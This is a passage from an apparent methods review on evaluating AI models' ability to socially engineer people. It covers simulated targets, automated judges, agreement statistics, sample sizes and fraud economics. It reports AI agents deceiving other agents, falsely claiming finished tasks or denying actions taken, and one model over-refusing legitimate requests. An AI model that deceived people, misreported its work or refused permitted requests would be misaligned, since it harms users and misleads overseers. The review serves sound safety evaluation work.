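In SEA, He and colleagues used the same model, GPT-5.4, as the attacker throughout. The attack success rates of 16.9% to 84.3% on the Chinese tasks therefore come from differences between the targets. The results also changed when the team used a separate set of English tasks:

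| Target model | Attack success, Chinese tasks | Attack success, English tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 43.1% |
| Gemini-3.1 | 52.5% | 38.8% |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 58.1% | 39.4% |
| Seed-2.0 | 79.4% | 94.4% |

GPT-5.4 was much harder to deceive than Gemini-3.1 in Chinese, but slightly easier in English. Language may not be the only reason for this difference, because the researchers wrote the Chinese and English tasks separately to suit different cultures and apps. Adding a safety prompt to GPT-5.4 reduced the rate of successful deception on the Chinese tasks from 18.1% to 0.6%.

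*Multimodal-SEA* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let the attacker support its story with forged images, documents and websites. Across 608 tasks, the attacker's success rates against seven target models ranged from 7.1% to 34.5%. These rates are not comparable with those in SEA, because the tasks, targets and attacking model all differed. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate, but it also refused 32.1% of legitimate requests. A target that refuses too much would make any model under test look harmless, so a simulation of people should include some ordinary requests to check that the target agrees to what most people would.

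Both benchmarks measure how well AI agents, rather than people, resist social engineering. An 84.3% success rate against Qwen3-8B is a good reason not to give that model access to a bank account, but it isn't evidence that the same conversations would defraud the model's users at that rate.

### What simulation can and cannot establish

Simulated targets are most useful for comparisons that change only one feature. In AIDG's conversations, for example, models that started with a guess about the secret succeeded 21.9% of the time, compared with 3.5% for models that started without one. A difference this large suggests that the effect of prior knowledge is worth testing with people. Researchers can also use simulations to find faults in their software and instructions before recruiting volunteers.

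Ranking models is another reasonable use, but one target isn't enough. Sadab and colleagues estimated that an asking agent's general success explained about 2.1% of the variation in the money transferred, and its success against particular opponents explained about 3.0%. If these estimates are right, general success would account for only about 41% of the lasting differences between agents tested on a single target (2.1 / (2.1 + 3.0)), and about 78% if results were averaged over five targets (2.1 / (2.1 + 3.0/5)). The estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that a ranking based only on conversations with GPT-4o could change considerably with another target.

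To track progress over time, testers have to keep using the same version of the target model with the same instructions. If a developer updates the target, a fall in the success rate may only mean that the target has become more suspicious. But newer models may get better at exploiting an old target's particular habits without getting better at deceiving people.

Simulation can't establish what share of people would disclose a secret, which people are most at risk, or how trust develops over weeks. A small study with human volunteers can help show how far to rely on simulation for other questions. If several models rank in the same order against volunteers as against simulated targets, the simulation is more credible for ranking other models. Testing more models makes this check stronger, because the two rankings would match by chance one time in six with three models but only one time in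 120 with five.

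## Automated judges of whether the objective was achieved

Simulations can produce more conversations than people have time to read, so evaluators usually use an automated judge to decide whether the model achieved its hidden objective in each one. If the judge wrongly marks 5% of failed conversations as successes, a model that never succeeds will appear to succeed 5% of the time.

Automated judges differ in how much they interpret. A search for an exact word involves no interpretation, a program that extracts personal facts must recognise them in ordinary language, and a language model applying a written standard must work out what happened in the whole conversation. Judges that interpret more can catch disclosures that a word search would miss, but their errors are harder to predict.

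### Searching for an exact match

The simplest judge searches the target's messages for the secret. For example, it can determine whether the target in OpenAI's codeword game said the word. The search takes almost no compute and produces the same result every time. It works best with a planted secret that nobody would mention by chance, such as an eight-digit staff number. It should cover only the target's messages, because otherwise a model that guesses the secret and says it first would get credit for a disclosure.

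A text search misses paraphrases, such as "the big hospital behind the cathedral" for St Anne's Hospital. In phone experiments, transcription adds more errors. The search also counts mentions that disclose nothing, such as "I've never worked at St Anne's". Testers can add spelling variants and exclude some phrases, but are unlikely to think of all of them.

A fixed rule can outperform a language model at a narrow task. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied AI customer-service agents that had failed at a task, and used lists of phrases to separate those that falsely claimed success from those that admitted failure. In a sample of 200 conversations, the phrase lists matched human labels 91.5% of the time, compared with 83.5% for GPT-5. The sample favoured the phrase lists because it excluded the fifth of failed conversations that they couldn't classify.

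### Software that extracts personal facts

An exact search doesn't help much when people talk about their own lives, because nobody knows in advance what they will reveal. For the King's College experiment, Zhan and colleagues used NuExtract, a language model trained to turn ordinary text into a structured record. They gave it a transcript and the list of 103 categories, and it returned entries such as an age or a job title. The categories came from privacy laws, US government guidelines and an academic classification of sensitive information. The team ran the model on the university's own computers so that no transcript went to an outside company.

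To check the program, one of the researchers hand-coded 60 randomly chosen dialogues, five from each of the 12 chatbots, with 1,612 turns in all. The researcher and the program agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.818, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Presidio, a Microsoft tool that predates large language models, reached 0.32. Two of the researchers also coded dialogues for other features, such as refusals to answer, and agreed with each other at 0.84. The tasks differed, but the similar scores suggest that the program did about as well as a second person would have.

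Zhan and colleagues consider this agreement high enough partly because they wanted to compare chatbots, not count disclosures exactly. That reasoning holds if the program errs in the same way for every chatbot, but five dialogues from each are too few to establish this. One false detection in every two conversations would hardly change the direct chatbot's count, but it could account for much of the benign chatbot's count, which was close to zero.

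The program also records invented ages as if they were real, which probably inflates the counts most for the direct and benefit-offering chatbots. The kappa of 0.818 does not reflect this error, because the researcher who coded the dialogues could not tell false ages from true ones either.

### What Cohen's kappa measures

Raw agreement can make a useless judge look good when successes are rare. If 10% of conversations succeed, a judge that answers "no" every time will agree with an accurate human 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, *P*ₒ, with the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, *P*ₑ. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of AI coding agents, gives the formula as:

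κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Suppose a person and a language model each mark 10 of 100 conversations as successes, and agree on 92 of the 100:

| | Person: success | Person: failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Model: success** | 6 | 4 |
| **Model: failure** | 4 | 86 |

If both had labelled at random at these rates, they would both have said "success" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of conversations and "failure" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so *P*ₑ is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. The person confirmed only 6 of the model's 10 successes, despite the 92% agreement overall.

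A weakness of kappa is that it depends on how common successes are. If both raters marked half of the conversations as successes and agreed on 92%, kappa would be 0.84. If each marked only one of 100 conversations as a success and they chose different ones, they would agree on 98%, but kappa would be about −0.01. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, a judge based on Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.85 for one kind of violation and slightly below zero for two others. The paper attributes such scores largely to how rarely the coding agents committed some violations.

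A report should therefore give both percentage agreement and kappa, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) does. The gap between them can be large even on a standard test. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 language-model judges and found that 85% agreement on a widely used set of chatbot answers corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48.

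Sensitivity and specificity are more useful than kappa for estimating a success rate. *Sensitivity* is the share of true successes that the judge marks as successes, and *specificity* is the share of true failures that it marks as failures. If the person in the table is always right, the model has a sensitivity of 6/10 = 0.60 and a specificity of 86/90 ≈ 0.96. It misses many successes but rarely marks a failure as a success, which the kappa of 0.56 doesn't show. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends evaluating judges by the average of the two, here 0.78.

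### A language model with a written standard

A language-model judge can read the transcript, the hidden objective, a written standard for success and, if the tester knows it, the true answer. It returns a verdict, ideally quoting the words that support it. It may recognise the hospital behind the cathedral and can usually tell a denial from a disclosure, but its verdict depends on how the standard defines success.

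*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) had three judges rate explanations of why a system had denied a request. The judges gave high marks to between 84% and 89% of explanations when asked whether the reasons were correct, but those marks barely predicted whether an explanation would help the person get the request allowed. Given one explanation that would help and one that wouldn't, a judge rated the helpful one higher only 56% to 62% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. When the judges were asked instead whether changing the facts named in the explanation would get the request allowed, two of them reached 97% and 92%, and the third reached 67%. Judges of social engineering should likewise be asked "Did the target name her current employer?" rather than "Did the attack work?"

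Raters can also agree closely when the standard is too loose to measure disclosure. Kumarage and colleagues counted a simulated attack as successful if it obtained sensitive information or gained the victim's trust for later manipulation. Two people and GPT-4o-mini labelled the 900 malicious conversations, and their Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, was 0.796. Kumarage and colleagues conclude that a well-instructed model can supply reliable labels. But a single figure for all three raters doesn't show whether the model agreed with the people as well as they agreed with each other. The success rate also isn't a disclosure rate, because a victim who trusted the attacker may have disclosed nothing.

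Judges agree more about concrete events than about how well an agent performed. When Xiao and colleagues compared three judge models, Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.82 to 0.87 for how much private information had leaked and 0.61 for how well the agent had achieved its goal and satisfied the recipient. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) used seven criteria to assess chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Kappa between individual judges and the human consensus ranged from 0.34 to 1.00, depending on the judge and the criterion. A judge that reliably detects disclosures may therefore be poor at deciding whether the target became suspicious, so judges need to be checked separately on each question.

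### Credit for trying

A judge may also credit a model for sounding successful. In customer-service conversations studied by Advani, agents sometimes announced refunds they had never made. Advani gave these conversations, mixed with real successes, to five judge models and tried five versions of the instructions. No combination ranked a real success above a false one more than 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, even when the judge had the full specification of the task. Confident closing language raised a conversation's completion score by about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, whether or not the agent had succeeded. The judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the strongest available, but the same error could occur in a test of social engineering if a chatbot wrote "Thanks, that tells me everything I need" to a target who had told it nothing. Requiring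 the judge to quote the target's own words is a simple protection.

A transcript alone can't show whether a target carried out a proxy request, because a target who writes "Done!" may not have installed the app. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) found a similar gap between messages and actions in 287 simulated banking cases where an AI agent broke a conduct rule. In 26.1% of them, two judges agreed that the agent had denied the action it had taken. A scripted follow-up question may have prompted some of these denials, but testers should still use software records of the action where they exist.

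In *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026), two doctoral students and a language model counted how often an AI agent claimed to have done something it hadn't. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.83 between the students and 0.79 between people and the model. Some statements were ambiguous even to careful readers. For example, "I've checked that" could mean that the agent had reread the conversation or that it had run a real check. The model sometimes counted conditional statements as claims. A judge that made the same error could count "I could send you the number" as a disclosure.

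### Judges from the same family

Judges may favour text written by models from their own developer. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this with yes-or-no criteria that a program could check, such as whether an answer contained commas. Some judges were more than 50% more likely to pass an answer that failed a criterion if they had written it. On programming problems, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to do so, but 97% of its verdicts there were correct, so the ratio compares small numbers of errors. A majority vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

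In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked medical answers from models in their own family 1.27 places higher than other judges did. But *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a test of how well models understand long dialogues, found an advantage of only 0.4 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). Neither study involved covert questioning. The bias may be weaker there, because the judge has to find a fact in the target's words instead of rating the model's writing. Using a judge from a different developer than both the model under test and the simulated target is still an easy precaution.

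### Why the judge should know the objective

If a judge is given the cooking chatbot's objective, which was to learn where the nurse works, it only has to look for that one fact. Otherwise, it could reasonably conclude that the objective was to learn about her diet or her working hours.

*ObjexMT* (Kim, Ha and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models infer a concealed aim. It used 2,817 conversations in which a user tries to get an AI to produce something harmful while disguising this over several turns. Six models each stated the user's aim in one sentence and gave their confidence. A scoring model then compared each sentence with the known aim, using a threshold set from 300 examples labelled by experts. The best model, Kimi K2, was right 61.2% of the time, and the worst 47.4%. These figures may be too high, because in the labelled examples the experts rejected about 18% of the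 answers that the scoring model counted as correct.

Accuracy depended heavily on how well the aim was hidden. GPT-4.1 identified the aim in 81.6% of the conversations that people wrote, but in only 16.2% of a software-generated set designed to hide it more thoroughly. The models' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, since answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong between 14.9% and 47.7% of the time, depending on the model. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. Kim and colleagues recommend telling the judge the objective wherever possible, and evaluators can always do this because they chose the objective.

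A filter monitoring real chatbots would have to detect an unknown aim, which is harder than checking for a known one. It would have no list of objectives to check against, and it would also have to decide whether there was a hidden aim at all, whereas every conversation in Kim and colleagues' test had one. A judge's high accuracy when given the objective is therefore little evidence that the same model could work as such a filter.

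Soroka, Chopra and colleagues (2025) faced a milder version of the problem in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions*, where they tried to identify what ordinary users wanted from AI systems. They note that when a model invents its own labels for users' goals, the labels depend on the order in which it receives the conversations. Their alternative relies partly on statistical grouping of similar conversations. It assumes that each user has one goal and usually achieves it, which doesn't suit a chatbot with both a public task and a hidden one.

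Knowing the objective could also lead a judge to report success where there was none. Testers can guard against this by mixing in conversations from a chatbot with no hidden objective and asking the judge the same question about all of them, without revealing which are which.

### Long conversations

Language models can lose track of long transcripts, such as those from a week-long exchange. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested whether models could keep track of changing facts over 100 turns, with questions of constant difficulty. Accuracy collapsed within about 20 turns when the models had the full history, but held up when a verified summary replaced it. The study tested models answering questions during a conversation, so it only suggests that models judging a finished transcript may have the same problem.

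*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 judges on generated pairs of conversations about scientific papers and financial reports. In each pair, one conversation had a single flaw inserted into one turn. A judge received credit only if it picked the better conversation and correctly named the flawed turn and the kind of flaw. Under the study's rating model, the odds of a fully correct answer on the same pair were nearly a thousand times higher for the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, than for the weakest, gpt-oss-20b. Weak judges tended to name evasiveness as the flaw, whatever the actual flaw was.

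Tang and colleagues also rewrote the instructions for one disappointing judge, Claude Opus 4.7, in four ways. None made it as good as its predecessor, and they conclude that switching judges helps more than rewording instructions. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* partly supports this. A better question helped two of the judges in that study a great deal, but the third remained unreliable. Clear instructions determine which question a judge answers, but a weak judge may still answer it badly.

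Asking the judge for the turn number and a quotation also helps in long social engineering tests, because a person can then check a reported disclosure in seconds without rereading a week of messages. These checks expose false successes, but someone still has to read whole transcripts to find disclosures the judge missed.

### The joint exercise by national AI institutes

Government testers have met many of these problems when judging AI agents that used simulated software tools rather than talking to people. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, by AI institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, France, Kenya and elsewhere. Two agents carried out tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information, in English and eight other languages. Two language models and human annotators then judged whether the agents had acted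 safely.

Depending on the language, the larger judge disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the smaller one on 23% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient than the annotators, which would make a dangerous model look safer, but both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so checking a judge in English is weak evidence that it will work in another language.

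Partial success caused some of the disagreement. When an agent started a harmful task and then paused to ask for clarification, people marked the case as a safety failure, but some judges passed it because the agent hadn't finished. In other cases, judges misread the task, for example by classifying a transfer of money from stolen accounts as harmless. One judge correctly identified that an agent had begun a task but still classified the result as an outright refusal. Tests of social engineering have similar borderline cases, such as a target who gives half of a phone number or promises to install an app tomorrow.

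The institutes' first instructions described only failures, so they later added definitions of a pass. The judges also had to identify the kind of risk each task involved, which the testers already knew, so France's institute tried a version without this step. The human labels were also imperfect, because annotators sometimes disagreed about whether the same behaviour was harmful, and some were readier than others to mark a case as impossible to judge.

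### Correcting a success rate for the judge's errors

A tester who knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity can correct the success rate it reports. The judge reports a success either when it recognises a true one or when it mistakes a failure for one:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend:

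true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. If the measured success rate is 30%, the corrected rate is (0.30 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.25 / 0.85, or 29.4%. If the measured rate is 8%, the corrected rate is 0.03 / 0.85, or 3.5%.

The first correction is small because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out, but in the second case they don't. Out of 1,000 conversations, about 35 truly succeeded and 965 failed. The judge correctly labels about 32 of the successes but also labels about 48 of the failures as successes, so more than half of the 80 observed successes are false. With these error rates, a judge overstates any true success rate below one third and understates any above it.

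The judge's sensitivity and specificity are also estimates. Suppose the tester measured them on 100 true successes and 100 true failures, and the 8% comes from 1,000 conversations. Lee and colleagues' method then gives a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of 0 to about 8%, so the test can't rule out that the model never succeeds. Running more conversations would hardly narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity. Measuring specificity on 1,000 failures instead of 100 would narrow it to between about 1% and 6%. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample first, then using it to decide how many successes and failures to label.

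### Error rates for each condition

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the ranking of two models can be reversed if testers save work by measuring a judge's error rates once and using them for every model. In the invented example below, chatbot B's conversations are chattier and contain many personal remarks that the judge often mistakes for disclosures.

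| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 25.0% | 20.0% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Observed success rate | 26.3% | 30.0% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 25.0% | 29.4% |
| Corrected with each chatbot's own error rates | 25.0% | 20.0% |

A tester who used A's error rates for both chatbots would conclude that B is more dangerous, even though A succeeds more often.

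Fiedler found such a reversal in real data from judges that marked two models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, one judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 for one model's answers but only 1.09 for the other's. Guessing would give a sum of 1. Because the correction divides by the sum minus 1, a sum of 1.09 magnifies any error in the observed rate about elevenfold. A tester with such a judge needs a better one, or people to read the transcripts.

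### A procedure for testers

The first step is to define success and failure in writing, with examples. The definitions should cover false answers, partial answers, facts the target volunteered and promises to act. Two people should then apply them separately to the same conversations. If they often disagree, the definitions need more work before anyone can use their labels to measure an automated judge's errors.

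People then label a sample of conversations from every condition and every model under test, without seeing the judge's verdicts or knowing which condition each conversation came from. If successes are rare, a random sample may contain too few of them, so testers can add more conversations the judge marked as successes. They must then weight judged successes and judged failures by how common each is among all the conversations, because the added cases would otherwise make the judge look more sensitive than it is.

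The testers use these labels to calculate sensitivity and specificity for each condition, and report the observed rate, the corrected rate and its confidence interval. If they change the judge's instructions after seeing its mistakes, they need to measure the error rates again on new conversations, because they have fitted the new instructions to the old conversations.

People should also decide the disputed cases, such as those in which two judges from different developers disagree or a judge can't quote a disclosure. *The Harness Is the Model* used judges from two developers, and its author coded 100 cases without seeing their labels. Kappa for one kind of false claim was 0.75, and rose to 0.90 after corrections to nine of the human codes. The author's first coding sheet had left out an identity check that the bank's system had already run. Reviewing only the disagreements can make agreement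 look better than it is, and a person and a model can make the same mistake, so reviewers should also recheck a random sample of the cases on which everyone agreed.

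## Comparison groups, sample sizes and what a success rate supports

Even if the judge makes no mistakes, a success rate means little without a comparison. The obvious comparison is a chatbot with no hidden objective, but testers can also use a web form or a human operator, and they learn something different from each.

### What to compare the model with

Suppose a chatbot with a hidden objective succeeds in 40% of its conversations. The table gives invented success rates for five comparison groups and the question each helps answer.

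| Comparison group | Success rate | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Benign chatbot | 35% | How much does the hidden objective add? |
| Web form | 10% | Does a conversation obtain more than a familiar way of asking? |
| Untrained person | 30% | Could the model replace an ordinary worker? |
| Skilled human social engineer | 50% | Could the model replace a specialist? |
| Untrained person assisted by the model | 45% | Does the model make an ordinary worker more effective? |

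With these numbers, the chatbot's 40% is four times the form's rate, but the hidden objective adds only 5 percentage points. The model does better than an untrained person and worse than a specialist.

To find out whether a model helps a human operator, a tester has to compare people who use it with similar people who don't. In the table, help from the model raises an untrained person's success rate from 30% to 45%. This comparison is the most relevant to current fraud, because the workers Gressel and colleagues interviewed used ChatGPT to write and translate messages but still ran the conversations themselves. None of the experiments with human targets described so far included an operator assisted by a model.

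The success rate per conversation can also fail to show how much a language model helps scammers. Some insiders described pilot projects in which one worker used a model to answer several victims at once. Suppose a worker goes from 10 conversations a week with a 20% success rate to 40 conversations with a 15% success rate. The rate falls, but the number of successes rises from two to six a week. Replacing the workers altogether would also make a syndicate harder for the police to raid, since it would no longer need hundreds of staff in one compound.

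### How good the human competitors are

Political persuasion offers the best evidence of how much the choice of human competitors matters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and several groups of people argue for British policies in text chats. They measured the change in agreement on a 100-point scale, relative to a chat about a neutral topic. The AI led ordinary online workers by 8.2 points and elite debaters by 4.6 points. The debaters included four world champions and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Coaching them with the AI that had beaten them reduced its lead to 4.1 points. A study that used only online workers would therefore have found a lead about twice as large as the lead over the coached debaters.

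The coaching result is also weak evidence about AI assistance. Debaters could review their earlier conversations and see what the AI would have written at any point, but their results improved by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. They wrote their own messages, so the experiment tested learning from a model rather than using one during a conversation.

The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to human length and speed. Without those limits, it averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the elite debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. A model that poses as a person has to write under similar limits, and the model in the week-long messaging experiment sent short, delayed texts. The persuasion results are therefore only weak evidence that a disguised model would outperform a skilled fraudster.

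Some studies also need a group that has no conversation. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment with 572 participants, some of whom acted as advisers. The others decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity, after talking to ChatGPT-5.5, after talking to a person, or with no advice. Neither kind of advice changed how people split the money. Without the no-advice group, both kinds might have seemed to work equally well.

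### Random assignment and the two designs

A comparison is fair only if the groups are alike. If volunteers could choose their chatbot, talkative people might prefer the one that asks more questions, and the testers would mistake their openness for the chatbot's skill. Random assignment makes talkative people equally likely to be in either group. Some differences will remain by chance, but they tend to shrink as the groups grow.

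In a *between-person* design, each participant meets only one chatbot. Zhan and colleagues chose this design for the King's College experiment to prevent one conversation from affecting the next. Someone who has just noticed a chatbot trying to find out their age will probably be more guarded with another. But people differ greatly in how much they reveal, so the groups have to be large for these differences to average out.

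In a *within-person* design, each participant talks to every partner and serves as their own comparison. This usually takes fewer people, but one conversation can affect later ones. Testers can randomise the order so that this effect doesn't always favour the same partner. Zhang and colleagues combined a within-person comparison of tasks with a between-person comparison of manipulative approaches.

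### How many people a study needs

*Power* is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Zhan and colleagues planned for 95% power to detect a medium-sized effect (*f* = 0.25), with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Here *f* is the spread of the group averages divided by the spread of individuals within each group. They calculated that they needed 462 people, or at least 39 for each of the 12 chatbots, and their final groups of 40 to 45 met that target.

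That power is for testing whether the 12 chatbots differ at all. With 39 people per group, the chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two particular chatbots is only about 60%. The team's main comparisons combined the three models that used each strategy, giving about 125 people per group and raising the chance to about 98%.

Studies of yes-or-no outcomes such as disclosure often need larger groups. With 39 people in each of two groups, a study has about an 80% chance of distinguishing a success rate of 20% from one of 50%. To have the same chance of distinguishing 20% from 30%, it needs about 290 people per group. A small study that finds no significant difference between a model and a person therefore hasn't shown that they are equally effective.

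### Testing the 46% against the 18%

At the end of the messaging experiment, 46% of participants agreed to the app request when it came from the model and 18% when it came from a human operator. Gressel and colleagues call the model's rate significantly higher, but give no test or p-value with that claim. The paired t-tests they describe are for the trust scores.

The percentages best match counts of 10 and 4 out of 22. Each participant received both requests, so the yes-or-no answers are paired. McNemar's test is suitable for paired answers of this kind, and a test for two separate groups would be wrong.

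The test uses only the people who agreed to exactly one of the two requests, because the answers of those who agreed to both or neither don't favour either partner. If the partners were equally effective, each person counted would be as likely to have agreed to one partner's request as to the other's. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) sets out this exact version of the test.

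The two percentages don't reveal how many people agreed to both requests, but there are only five possibilities:

| Agreed to both | Only the model's | Only the person's | Exact p-value | Mid-p value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.070 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.109 | 0.065 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.146 | 0.092 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.180 | 0.118 |

In the top row, everyone who agreed for the person also agreed for the model. Six others agreed only for the model. The exact p-value is the probability that six coin tosses all land on the same side, which is 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.031. This is the only case in which the exact p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

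The exact test is conservative with small samples. *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (2019) uses a less strict alternative, the mid-p test, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. By that test, the result is also significant if three people agreed to both requests. If the two answers were unrelated, about two people would have agreed to both by chance. The true number was probably at least two, because some people are more willing than others to install an app for anyone. The exact p-value is therefore most likely between 0.03 and 0.11.

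The result is suggestive, but it is weaker evidence than the difference in trust scores (p = 0.007). The size of the gap is also very uncertain. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 9 to 46 percentage points in the top row and from −4 to 59 in the bottom row.

A repeat of the experiment wouldn't need a very large sample. *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (2026) explains that the test's power depends on how many people respond differently to the two treatments, as well as on the difference in rates. If the true gap is 27 points, a within-person design would need about 30 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it under the conditions in the top row, and about 70 under those in the bottom row. A between-person design would need about 45 people in each group.

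### From volunteers to victims

Even a precise result from volunteers may not apply to victims of fraud. Gressel and colleagues argue that their participants, most of whom had university degrees, were probably more digitally literate than typical targets and therefore harder to deceive. But the participants had also agreed to talk to both partners every day, which strangers rarely do. The first bias would lower the measured success rate and the second would raise it, and nobody knows which is larger.

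Getting and holding people's attention is also a problem in persuasion research. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) cautions that real-world effects may depend on people's willingness to hold long, demanding conversations. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. Fraudsters have the same difficulty with their opening message.

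Fraudsters can choose whom to pursue. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that workers had to learn a target's job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience in the first few conversations, and that the team then decided whether to continue. Teams look for money and for signs such as loneliness and low scepticism, and drop everyone else. If 5% of people would comply with a request 60% of the time, and everyone else 2% of the time, an experiment with a random sample would find a success rate of about 5%, but a fraudster who could identify the susceptible people would succeed with 60% of them. An average success rate among volunteers can therefore greatly understate the risk to the people criminals select.

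Low stakes are another limitation. In a further experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence. In the advice study, where £97 was at stake, talking to a model had no effect. The larger sum may not explain the difference, since the fundraising model had explicit instructions to increase donations. Still, a result with at most £1 at stake is poor evidence that a model could persuade people to part with their savings.

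Most experiments also involve much shorter contact than a romance scam, which can last for months. Longer contact can build more trust, but it also gives the target more time to consult a friend. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Such a decline matters less for fraud than for politics, because a fraudster needs the influence to last only until the victim sends the money.

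Comparisons between a model and a person probably carry over to real life better than success rates do, because unusual volunteers affect both results. The AI's lead over human persuaders was significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined. But a criminal's income depends on the success rate itself, as well as the number and cost of attempts.

### When a low success rate is enough

A skilled fraudster who deceives 20% of 50 targets has 10 victims, while a model that deceives 1% of 10,000 targets has 100. If the average loss per victim is the same, the model does ten times as much harm, even though its success rate is a twentieth of the fraudster's.

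An attempt is profitable on average when:

success rate > cost of an attempt / gain from a success

If an attempt costs $0.40 and a success brings in $500, the break-even rate is 0.08%, or one success in 1,250 attempts. A small experiment can't rule out a rate that low. If none of 100 volunteers complies, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Testers would need to see no successes among about 3,700 volunteers to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.08%.

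But reaching people also costs money. In an invented example, a campaign sends 100,000 opening messages. If 2% of people reply and a tenth of those are still talking after a week, 200 remain. If 46% of them install an app and a tenth of those later invest money, the campaign has about 9 victims, or fewer than one for every 10,000 messages.

Gressel and colleagues report that scammers often set up social media profiles with bought identities that cost $70 to $100. If each profile can send 1,000 messages before the platform blocks it, the campaign needs 100 profiles, which cost up to $10,000. The 2,000 conversations cost another $2,000 at $1 each. That comes to about $1,300 per victim, most of it spent on reaching people rather than on the model. The campaign would still be very profitable, since romance-baiting victims often lose tens of thousands of dollars. Halving the price of the model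 would cut the campaign's costs by only 8%, while blocking profiles twice as fast would nearly double them.

Estimates from political campaigning also suggest that the cost of reaching people limits the savings from automation. Simon cites research estimating that, with that cost included, persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional methods, a saving of 25% to 52%.

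### Human trials or automated tests

The AI Security Institute's human influence team regards randomised trials with people as the best way to measure influence, and Gausen (2025) sets out the case in a talk, *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*. Automated tests can show whether a model produces manipulative or persuasive text, and testers can run them regularly. But the text's effect on a person's behaviour or state of mind depends on who reads it, how long the contact lasts and the setting, and automated tests can't measure that effect.

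In one of the team's trials, 3,500 people talked over a month to models that differed in how strongly they encouraged a relationship with the user. Participants came to seek out the AI more even as they enjoyed its company less. An automated test would probably have missed this change, because a simulated user has no loneliness or daily routine.

The team also tested elicitation directly. Gausen describes games in which 16,000 people had an incentive to withhold information if their partner was an AI, and concludes that AI systems are better than humans at extracting secrets. This is by far the largest experiment on the subject, but the talk gives no success rates, so the size of the AI's advantage is unclear. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that the team had run dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants by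 December 2026. Gausen had put the total at nearly 100,000 a year earlier, so the two figures evidently cover different sets of studies. Most of these participants took part in research on political persuasion, which is less relevant to fraud than the secret-extraction games.

The main arguments against relying on trials are that they are expensive and slow. Paying participants can be fairly cheap. The 600 people who completed the King's College experiment received $4 each, or $2,400 in total. Skilled human competitors cost much more. The professional fundraisers in the donation experiment earned £140 an hour and held 1,020 conversations that typically lasted 10 minutes, so their talking time alone would have cost roughly £24,000.

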